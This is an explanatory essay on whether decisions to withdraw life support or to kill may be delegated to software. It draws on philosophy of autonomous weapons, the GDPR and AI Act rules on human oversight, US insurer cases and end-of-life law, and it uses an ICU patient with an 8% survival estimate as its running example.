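A rule for adults in intensive care could specify whom doctors must consult rather than what they must decide. A hospital that stopped treatment whenever the chance of survival was below 10% would ignore the woman's threshold of 3%. When the chance was between 1% and 50%, the hospital could instead require doctors to find out the patient's threshold, from the patient or a surrogate, before stopping treatment. Every patient would get the same procedure, but at an 8% chance of survival, doctors would keep treating the woman and stop treating the man who hated the ventilator.

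## Which decisions are held to be non-delegable, and why

Suppose a hospital replaced the consultation about whether to stop life support with software that always made the same choice as a careful doctor. Many people would still object because they think a person must make that decision. They regard it as non-delegable, meaning that a particular person or body must make it and may not hand it to a machine or to anyone else.

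Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an early case in 1976 that some decisions should not be delegated to computers. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* reports that he called the idea of a computer serving as a judge or therapist "a monstrous obscenity".

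According to the SSRC's Just Tech summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a calculation that people can program, while choosing depends on judgement, which can include emotions and other things that don't reduce to mathematics. In these terms, software can decide that an 8% chance is above the woman's threshold of 3%, but only she could choose to accept a week on a ventilator for a 3% chance.

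His book gives two reasons for keeping such choices from computers. The first is that nobody knew how to make a computer wise, so people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom. The second is that a computer would reach even a correct decision "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A better computer might remove the first objection, but the second would remain.

### Four claims about delegation

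People who say that a machine must not make a decision may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Handing it over is impossible | An apology, which isn't yours if someone else makes it | Nothing |
| Handing it over is possible but wrong | A soldier lets a machine pick whom to shoot | A better moral argument |
| An institution reserves it | A hospital lets only consultants authorise withdrawal of a ventilator | A new rule |
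| Current systems aren't good enough | Nobody has tested the model on local patients | Better evidence or a better model |

A doctor who thinks a computer should never withdraw a ventilator can test her view by imagining a perfectly calibrated model. If her objection disappears, she was objecting to current systems. Better calibration might also persuade a hospital to change its rule that a consultant must decide, but the consultant would still have to decide until the rule changed.

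The claim that delegation is impossible fits the woman's own consent, but it rules out her daughter as well as software. Anyone who objects only to software has to identify something that the daughter or the doctor has and the software lacks.

### Machines that decide to kill

Philosophers have argued about this most fully in the case of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues roughly as follows:

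1. Nobody may take a life without first judging whether this particular killing is justified.
2. Only a responsible human being can make that judgement.
3. A commander may pass the authority to kill only to another responsible human being, whom the commander must then oversee.
4. A weapon is not a responsible human being, so a commander may not pass the authority to it.

Asaro thinks that the laws of war need interpretation in a way that the rules of chess do not. He illustrates how much judgement this takes with the case of civilians who join in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidance, a civilian becomes a legitimate target only by doing something that is likely to cause enough harm, would cause it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A soldier who sees a man driving a lorry towards the front has to work out what he is carrying, for whom and why.

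Asaro makes four claims against letting machines initiate killing. He expects them to perform worse than people for some time, thinks that delegating the decision would be wrong however well they performed, reads existing law as requiring human judgement, and argues that human judgement is part of what makes something a system of justice. Better engineering could overturn only the first claim. He adds that similar arguments might apply to other automated decisions, including denial of healthcare.

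The roboticist Ronald Arkin believes that robots could behave more ethically in war than soldiers do. According to Sparrow's *Robots and Respect*, his reasons are that a robot can accept more risk to confirm a target, may have better sensors, can combine information faster, and won't shoot out of fear or anger.

Arkin's standard is the average soldier rather than a perfect one. Dakota Digital Academy's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* explains that he relies mainly on a US Army study from the Iraq war, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

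Many of Sparrow's objections to Arkin concern what machines can do. A weapon must distinguish a rifle from a folded umbrella, and a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. Sparrow doubted that a computer could make some of these judgements without human-level general intelligence. AI has improved greatly since he wrote, which makes these objections a poor basis for a permanent ban, though it doesn't establish that any weapon can make such judgements reliably in battle. Sparrow also thinks the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit.

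Asaro's main reply to Arkin doesn't depend on the state of technology. He says that if a machine is better than soldiers at recognising civilians, it should advise them. But people using an accurate machine's advice often do worse than the machine would alone. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill four civilians, while soldiers using its advice would wrongly kill ten. Asaro's rule would then result in six more wrongful deaths, which he has to defend because he says no level of performance would justify replacing the person. On Arkin's standard, the army should use the autonomous weapon. If the soldiers instead caught two of the weapon's four mistakes and added none, both positions would favour leaving the decision to them.

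Applied to a hospital, Asaro's argument implies that a model could supply the probability but not decide whether to stop treatment. He also thinks a human decision-maker needs training, information and enough time to deliberate. He warns that a person who presses a button to approve each target in a stream "may be no better than an automaton". A doctor with 20 seconds to approve each withdrawal of treatment would also lack enough time to deliberate, even if the model had supplied only a probability.

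### Someone must answer for the death

In an earlier paper, *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow argued that if a sophisticated autonomous weapon committed a war crime, nobody could fairly take the blame. The programmers could not have predicted what it would do, the commander would not have controlled its choice of target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. If an army may kill only when someone can answer for each death, it may not use such a weapon.

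The best reply to the argument that machines leave a gap in responsibility is that people can take on responsibility by choosing to use them. A commander who knows that a weapon wrongly kills four civilians in every 1,000 encounters, and sends it anyway, can be held responsible for those deaths. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the Red Cross legal adviser Georgia Hinds says that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law, but that the commander remains accountable. If so, there may be no gap. It would still be unfair to blame a commander for an attack that no one could have foreseen.

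The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests building military robots that can respond to human blame. This might stop a robot from repeating a mistake, but a bereaved family may want a person to explain what happened and admit that it was wrong.

If a model only supplies the probability, the doctor who acted on it can explain the decision to the woman's daughter. If software also makes the choice, the hospital's medical director can answer for installing it but may be unable to explain why it stopped this patient's treatment. Whether that is enough depends on what answering for a death involves. The hospital can pay compensation and correct its software even if nobody considered the woman's case, but then nobody can tell her daughter how they weighed it.

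### A jury that thinks someone else will decide

People can also have the authority to decide without feeling responsible for the decision. The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985). Bobby Caldwell had killed a shopkeeper during a robbery, and his lawyers asked the jurors to think about the gravity of sentencing a man to death. The prosecutor told the jurors that their decision was not final, because a higher court would automatically review it, and they sentenced Caldwell to death.

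The Supreme Court overturned the sentence, holding that a death sentence cannot stand if the state has led the jury to believe that responsibility for it lies elsewhere. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that an appeal court normally presumes the sentence was right and never sees the defendant in person. Jurors with doubts might vote for death because they expected the higher court to correct any mistake, and that court might uphold the sentence out of respect for the jury, so nobody would have fully decided that the man should die.

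The rule covers only death sentences, and the Court later limited it to statements that mislead jurors about their role. It also does not bar predictions from being presented to juries. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Court had allowed psychiatrists to testify that a murderer was likely to be violent again, although the American Psychiatric Association said such predictions were wrong about two times in three. An expert may therefore give jurors even a poor estimate, as long as they understand that the decision is theirs.

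Something similar could happen to the woman on the ventilator. Her doctor might sign an order to stop treatment, believing that the ethics committee will examine it closely. The committee might approve it because the doctor knows the patient, and the software company might state in its instructions that clinicians make all decisions. If each relies on the others, nobody has judged whether an 8% chance is enough for her. Nobody could tell this from the doctor's signature, just as nobody could tell from the jury's vote what the jurors believed about their role.

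Some experimental evidence supports the Court's worry. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with at most 16% when they could set a general goal for a machine that reported for them. Cheating for small sums is very different from ending a life, but the result suggests that people accept conduct from a machine that they would avoid themselves.

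### Consideration from someone who understands death

Another argument is that a person whose life is at stake has a claim to have the loss weighed by someone who understands what it means to die. Human Rights Watch says that autonomous weapons cannot understand or respect the value of a life, and that their algorithms "reduce people to data points". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

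Sparrow's version concerns respect between enemies. He argues that even in war soldiers must be able to regard the people they attack as people, and that an army which sends machines to choose its victims treats them like vermin. He accepts that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as it does in the treatment of corpses.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics of autonomous weapons have had difficulty explaining why it matters morally whether a machine or a person kills a soldier. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a life. In their view, a soldier who holds this permission to kill can't transfer it to a robot.

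Sharkey (2018) replies that dignity is ambiguous and that other weapons violate it too, so opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on it alone. An artillery crew firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away, for example, gives no thought to the individuals there. Kahn (2022) proposes an alternative to a complete ban. On his view, a weapon meets a basic standard of respect if it attacks only when necessary and spares civilians as far as possible, as a responsible soldier would, and a good enough machine could do this.

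Patients differ from enemy soldiers because they can agree in advance to let a machine decide. The woman might trust software that follows her 3% threshold more than a doctor who understands death but ignores her wishes. If she never agreed, then under the argument she has a claim to have a person consider her case before treatment stops. But the argument is no reason to reject a model's probability, since nobody expects a blood-test machine to understand death either.

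### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a complete set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes make moral mistakes. This objection is less of a problem for systems that learn from examples, although they can learn the wrong lesson.

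Their other objection would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. They imagine a soldier who goes to war because he wants to kill people of a particular race, but attacks only legitimate targets. Something is wrong with sending him, because he kills for a bad reason. A machine has no reasons of its own, so it can't kill for the right reasons either.

Purves and colleagues accept that a weapon's benefits could outweigh this objection. The objection applies to a landmine that recognises soldiers, because it would select whom to kill without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary landmine, which doesn't select its victims. Even so, they don't conclude that an army must keep using ordinary mines, which also kill civilians. In the example of the 1,000 encounters, they could accept the autonomous weapon if it saved enough lives, whereas Asaro could not.

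*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for good reasons. A weapon that can't act for bad reasons may therefore be preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones. On this view, the objection holds only if the alternative is an ideal soldier. The comparison with a racist soldier may also be misleading, because the worst thing about him seems to be his contempt for the people he kills, which a machine doesn't have.

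A hospital can have the same problem. Suppose a doctor stops treating the man with the 17% threshold because she wants his bed for a friend. His family could rightly complain about her reason, even though he would have wanted treatment to stop at an 8% chance of survival. The people who buy and configure software also have interests. In an opinion piece for Fox News, the neurosurgeon Anthony DiGiorgio and a colleague criticise a proposal for AI to speak for patients who can't. They warn that an algorithm that favoured withdrawing treatment might save money for Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, while one that favoured continuing it might bring in money for a hospital.

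A system's estimate can be accurate whatever the motives of its builders, and a hospital can check that accuracy against outcomes, at least for patients who stayed on treatment. A hospital concerned about the reasons behind a decision should therefore ask why someone chose a particular system and threshold.

### The talks in Geneva

An international treaty could turn the moral claim about killing into a rule that only people may decide to kill. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss such a treaty. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Russia called restrictions premature. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

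In a compromise on 21 November, the negotiators agreed that countries will work on an "instrument" and that a group of government experts will report in 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the decision does not mention binding rules. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted a binding treaty.

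The Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses "a moral red line", and that better technology cannot fix this. Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), the president of the Red Cross committee, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

Existing laws of war bind commanders who use autonomous weapons, but the parties have not agreed on a treaty that reserves the decision to kill for a human. Their failure to agree is evidence of what powerful states want and has little bearing on whether Asaro is right.

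### Individuals and statistical groups

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made the death penalty mandatory for first-degree murder. The lead opinion objected that such a law treats defendants as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass". A similar argument against basing decisions on survival estimates is that people have a right to be judged on facts about themselves, whereas an estimate describes a group.

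The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) doubts that anyone can avoid statistical reasoning. A doctor who examines a patient also relies on what happened to similar patients. He holds that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get. Software with better inputs could meet that requirement, so this version of the argument counts only against current systems.

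Benjamin Eidelson (2015) offers a version of the objection that more data would not resolve. He thinks respecting people as individuals includes giving weight to how they have shaped their own lives and not presuming they will choose as others like them do. This is a strong objection to inferring the woman's threshold from her age, sex and religion when her daughter can report what she said. It hardly affects an estimate based on blood pressure and kidney function, which aren't choices.

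Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, also expects AI to help with prognosis but is less optimistic about using language models to work out what a patient would have wanted (Harvard Gazette, *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?*). Asked whether humans should always make end-of-life decisions, she said "always" is a strong word but that she would be hard-pressed to give those decisions up.

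### Duties that belong to a role

Some duties seem to belong to a particular person because of their role. DiGiorgio and his colleague argue that a patient entrusts a surrogate to judge and decide in circumstances that nobody could foresee, as well as to report the patient's wishes. If the woman chose her daughter for her judgement, a daughter who simply follows the software has not done what her mother asked. She can still rely on a model or a doctor for the probability, because her mother didn't choose her for her knowledge of pneumonia.

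The main reply is that institutions create most roles and can change them. Transplant surgeons in Britain used to choose who received a liver, but a formula now determines most of those choices. Patients have criticised the formula, but they have mostly asked for a better one. A duty that belongs to a role may only reflect how an institution currently divides the work. The case against delegation is much stronger for a daughter whom the patient chose than for a doctor who happened to be on duty.

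### What people refuse to delegate

Whether people accept machine decisions does not determine whether those decisions are wrong. Some people once objected to pain relief in childbirth, and some punishments have been unjust despite public support. Hospitals still need to know how patients and staff would react.

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies on driving, law, medicine and war. Participants objected to machines making moral decisions even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. They were more willing to let a machine advise a person than decide alone. Making the machine seem more expert did not remove the aversion.

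Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl (2018) found a similar reluctance in a laboratory experiment, *Rage Against the Machine*. People hesitated to give a machine a task that affected someone else, and observers judged those who did so rather critically. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained the reluctance. Chiara Longoni and colleagues, however, found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that patients resisted medical AI partly because they expected it to overlook what was unique about them. Better personalisation might therefore reduce this resistance, but it would probably not persuade people who object to machines making moral decisions at all.

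Surveys suggest both kinds of objection are common. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60% of Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. When Ipsos polled adults in 28 countries around the end of 2020, about six in ten opposed autonomous weapons and about one in five supported them. Roughly two-thirds of the opponents said these weapons would cross a moral line, and just over half worried that nobody would be accountable. Both surveys predate today's AI systems, so attitudes may have changed.

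People's behavior may also differ from what they say they would accept. Someone who would refuse to let a machine make the choice may still follow its advice, as most participants did when the robot disagreed with them in the simulated drone strikes.

In the Moment, a research programme that the American defence research agency DARPA announced in 2022, studies whether people would delegate triage, the ranking of casualties for treatment. Its researchers build algorithms that imitate how trusted medics weigh competing aims when there are too many casualties to treat at once. They planned to show experienced medics the decisions of several humans and algorithms, without saying which were which, and ask which decision-makers they would delegate to. This design can test whether medics trust the decisions. To test whether medics object to a machine making those decisions, the researchers would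 also have to tell them which ones came from an algorithm and ask again.

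## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that supplying a probability can itself be the decision. The case arose after a lender refused a woman a loan and she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. A hospital could make much the same argument about its model, because the software only supplies a probability and a doctor signs the order.

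### When a probability counts as a decision

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. It told the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them just as seriously. The CJEU read the article as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

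According to the CJEU, a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency that produced the score would not have to explain it, and the bank could not. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave.

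Suppose a hospital's model gives 200 patients less than a 10% chance of survival, including the woman with pneumonia at 8%. If doctors withdraw treatment from 196 of them, a court could apply the same reasoning and treat the estimate as the decision, even though a doctor signed every order. If they withdraw it from 110 after talking to the families, that argument is much weaker.

The CJEU did not say what percentage would be enough, and doctors can often agree with a model without relying on it. They might have stopped treatment for 190 of the 196 patients without seeing the model's estimate. To find out how strongly they relied on the estimate, a court would need to know what they thought before they saw it.

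The case concerned credit, and it is unclear how far the judgment extends to medicine. A hospital that runs its own model can explain the estimate, so the gap that worried the CJEU may not arise. In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, Van Kolfschooten (2024) argues that the judgment opens the way to a broad reading of Article 22 for patients, and concludes that the article's application to tools that assist doctors will depend on how much weight the doctor gives the output. European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful, which requires someone competent who can change the decision.

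If Article 22 did apply, a hospital would have particular difficulty with unconscious patients. An automated decision based on health data requires either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The woman can't consent, and whether her daughter could consent for her would depend on national law. Without consent or such a law, the hospital would need a doctor who really decides.

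Article 22 makes no exception for accurate models. An accurate model may attract more legal scrutiny than an inaccurate one, because doctors will follow it more often.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, which activeMind.legal reproduces, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

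Being aware of automation bias doesn't prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on developers, the law does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that a duty to make people aware of it is hard to enforce. Even if a developer puts a warning on the screen, the hospital still determines how much time the doctor has to consider the prediction.

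Article 14 also does not require a person to approve every output. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for a survival estimate, even one that could lead a doctor to withdraw a ventilator.

Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a triage system that is a medical device is high-risk if it meets the conditions in the rules for regulated products. Otherwise it is high-risk because triage is on the list. The guidelines include a system that flags waiting emergency calls as life-threatening, even though a human call-taker decides what to do. They exclude software that estimates healing times to help a hospital manage its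 beds.

An intensive care survival model would probably count as a medical device, because EU law includes prognosis among the purposes that make software a medical device. This classification affects when the rules start. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the original date for medical devices.

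| System | Original start | Start now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Triage software that is not a medical device | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI that is a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A developer that lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy a survival model in 2029 that was never built to meet Article 14. The original Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, and that deadline may cover some public hospitals. Medical device law still applies in the meantime.

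The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, but van Kolfschooten notes that this right does not cover decisions made with medical devices. A patient ranked by simple triage software may therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than a patient whose doctors relied on a survival model.

### American laws on insurers

Several US states allow only clinicians to deny insurance coverage for care as medically unnecessary. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to judge medical necessity. A doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, not the software, must make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on that ground, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer could not let its model deny payment for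 the woman's ventilator because it gave her an 8% chance.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025, but the laws differ in strictness. Texas bars insurers from using an automated system to make such a refusal even in part, while Nebraska prohibits only using AI as the sole basis for one. An insurer in Nebraska could comply by adding a human reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software.

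These laws concern payment, so they don't stop a hospital doctor from following a model. They also don't cover many patients, because federal law largely exempts employers' self-funded health plans and private Medicare plans from state insurance rules. The woman is 71, so she would probably have Medicare if she were American. The federal agency that runs Medicare told private Medicare plans in 2024 that an algorithm may help with coverage decisions, but that the plan must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

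Patients have also sued insurers. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a tool used by a UnitedHealth subsidiary to predict how long patients will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The families who sued in 2023 say the company cut off payment when the predicted stay ended, and that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. They also say only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so that rate may not hold for refusals in general. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

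In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrode them. He let the families' breach-of-contract claim proceed because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. A judge in Kentucky later allowed part of a similar suit against Humana to go ahead. Neither judge decided whether an algorithm had replaced the doctors, and neither case had reached trial by the end of 2025.

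Another suit concerns Cigna's PxDx system, which checks claims against lists of approved tests and diagnoses and makes no predictions. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of it. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the suit proceed too.

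### Who may end treatment when doctors and family disagree

If the woman's doctors want to withdraw the ventilator at 8% and her daughter wants to continue, the law where they live determines who has the final say.

In Texas, the doctors can take the dispute to the hospital's ethics committee, which is not bound by the woman's threshold of 3%. If the committee agrees that treatment is medically inappropriate, the hospital must help look for another provider willing to treat her. If none accepts her within 25 days, the hospital may stop treatment. The period was ten days until the state changed the law in 2023, and a judge can extend it if another provider is likely to be found. The law protects doctors from liability if they follow this procedure.

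Canadian law varies by province. In *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada held that withdrawing life support counts as treatment under Ontario's consent law, so doctors there need the surrogate's consent to withdraw it. If they think the daughter is wrong to refuse, they can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, a tribunal. The daughter must follow any applicable wish her mother expressed while capable, and otherwise act in her mother's best interests. The board might have to decide whether "nearly anything for a chance of getting home" covers an 8% chance.

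In England, a relative has no general power to consent to or refuse treatment for an adult. If doctors and family can't agree, the hospital should ask the Court of Protection, where a judge decides what is in the patient's best interests. The UK Supreme Court held in *Aintree v James* (2013) that the judge must consider this from the patient's point of view. The daughter's account of her mother's wishes would therefore carry great weight, but she could not veto the withdrawal. The judge also can't order doctors to give treatment they consider clinically inappropriate.

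A different person therefore judges in each place whether the same 8% chance is enough to continue treatment. An Ontario surrogate can keep treatment going at a chance that a Texas committee would reject. A more accurate estimate could inform the decision in all three places, but it would not settle the decision under any of these laws.

A Texas case also shows that who decides can affect what anyone learns about a prognosis. In 2019, a Fort Worth hospital decided to stop treating a baby, Tinslee Lewis, because her doctors saw no prospect of recovery. Courts blocked the withdrawal while her mother sued, and the girl went home in April 2022. One case can't show how often doctors are wrong, but if the hospital had withdrawn treatment in 2019, her death would have seemed to confirm the prognosis.

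### Liability for following or rejecting AI

A doctor who has the authority to decide may still worry about being sued. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested how people judge a doctor whose patient came to harm. The analysis included 1,202 American adults, who could serve on juries; 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint; and 1,358 German adults as a comparison. Participants answered in 2023 and 2024.

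Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened after chemotherapy. The researchers randomly varied whether the hospital's AI had recommended a standard or non-standard dose, and whether the doctor followed or rejected the advice. Participants were told that the dose had caused the harm, then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

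| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | Non-standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard | Followed | Non-standard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended a non-standard dose, whether the doctor followed or rejected the advice made no significant difference to the ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings equivalent, but their test could rule out only gaps larger than half a standard deviation.

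The two middle rows isolate the effect of the AI's support, because the doctor gave the non-standard dose in both. American adults rated that choice 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, and German doctors rated it 0.76 points higher. Among German adults the gap was 0.07, which could easily be chance. An AI recommendation therefore gave a doctor who departed from usual practice some protection when American adults or German doctors were judging.

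These are ratings of one invented cancer case, not verdicts, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale. The German doctors came from only four university hospitals. Still, the results are consistent with the mock trials of radiologists described earlier, in which jurors were harder on doctors who missed something an AI had flagged.

A hospital can turn a survival estimate into a recommendation by attaching a rule to it. Suppose a hospital's usual practice is to stop treatment when the chance of survival is below 10%, and its software recommends withdrawal for the woman, whose chance is 8%. A doctor who keeps treating her is rejecting standard advice, which was the worst-rated position in the experiment. If the usual practice is instead to continue for as long as the family wants treatment, the same recommendation is non-standard, and the doctor has more freedom to reject it. By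 adopting a cut-off, the hospital could make it legally riskier for doctors to keep treating patients who want treatment even at a lower chance of survival.

The chance of a successful lawsuit adds to this pressure. In the experiment, the treatment was known to have caused the harm. But if a doctor wrongly withdraws the ventilator, the daughter may have to prove that her mother would probably have gone home, and the 8% estimate is evidence against her. Some American states allow compensation for losing a smaller chance, but many courts require the lost chance to have been above 50%. A low estimate can therefore protect a doctor who acts on it, even if the estimate was wrong.

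Developers may face more claims under a new EU directive that treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A family might then be able to claim against both the hospital and the maker of a defective survival model.

### What makes a review more than a signature

Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, or 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A company or hospital that employs enough reviewers for only 100 hours of review has already determined how carefully they will read. Even five minutes would hardly be enough for a decision about life support, which also requires a conversation with the family.

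The reviewer also needs information that the software does not display. For the woman on the ventilator, this includes which facts the model used, how often doctors had withdrawn treatment from the patients in its training data, and what she told her daughter. Without this information, a doctor can't tell whether the 8% on the screen is her chance of survival with treatment, or whether she would consider that chance enough to continue treatment.

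Competence means knowing both the illness and the model's weaknesses. Van Kolfschooten doubts that clinicians can always play a meaningful part, because many systems are too complex and opaque for them to see what went wrong. An experienced intensive care doctor may still review a model's output poorly if nobody has shown her which kinds of patient it fails for.

Finally, the reviewer must be free to override the system. STAT reported in 2023 that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. Staff with such a target can override the prediction in principle, but will have trouble doing so often.

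A hospital could test whether reviewers have this freedom by giving them old cases with errors planted in the estimates and measuring how many they catch in the time they normally have. It would learn more this way than by counting how often they overrule the model, since a doctor who reads every case carefully may never overrule an excellent model, and one who overrules it often may be guessing.
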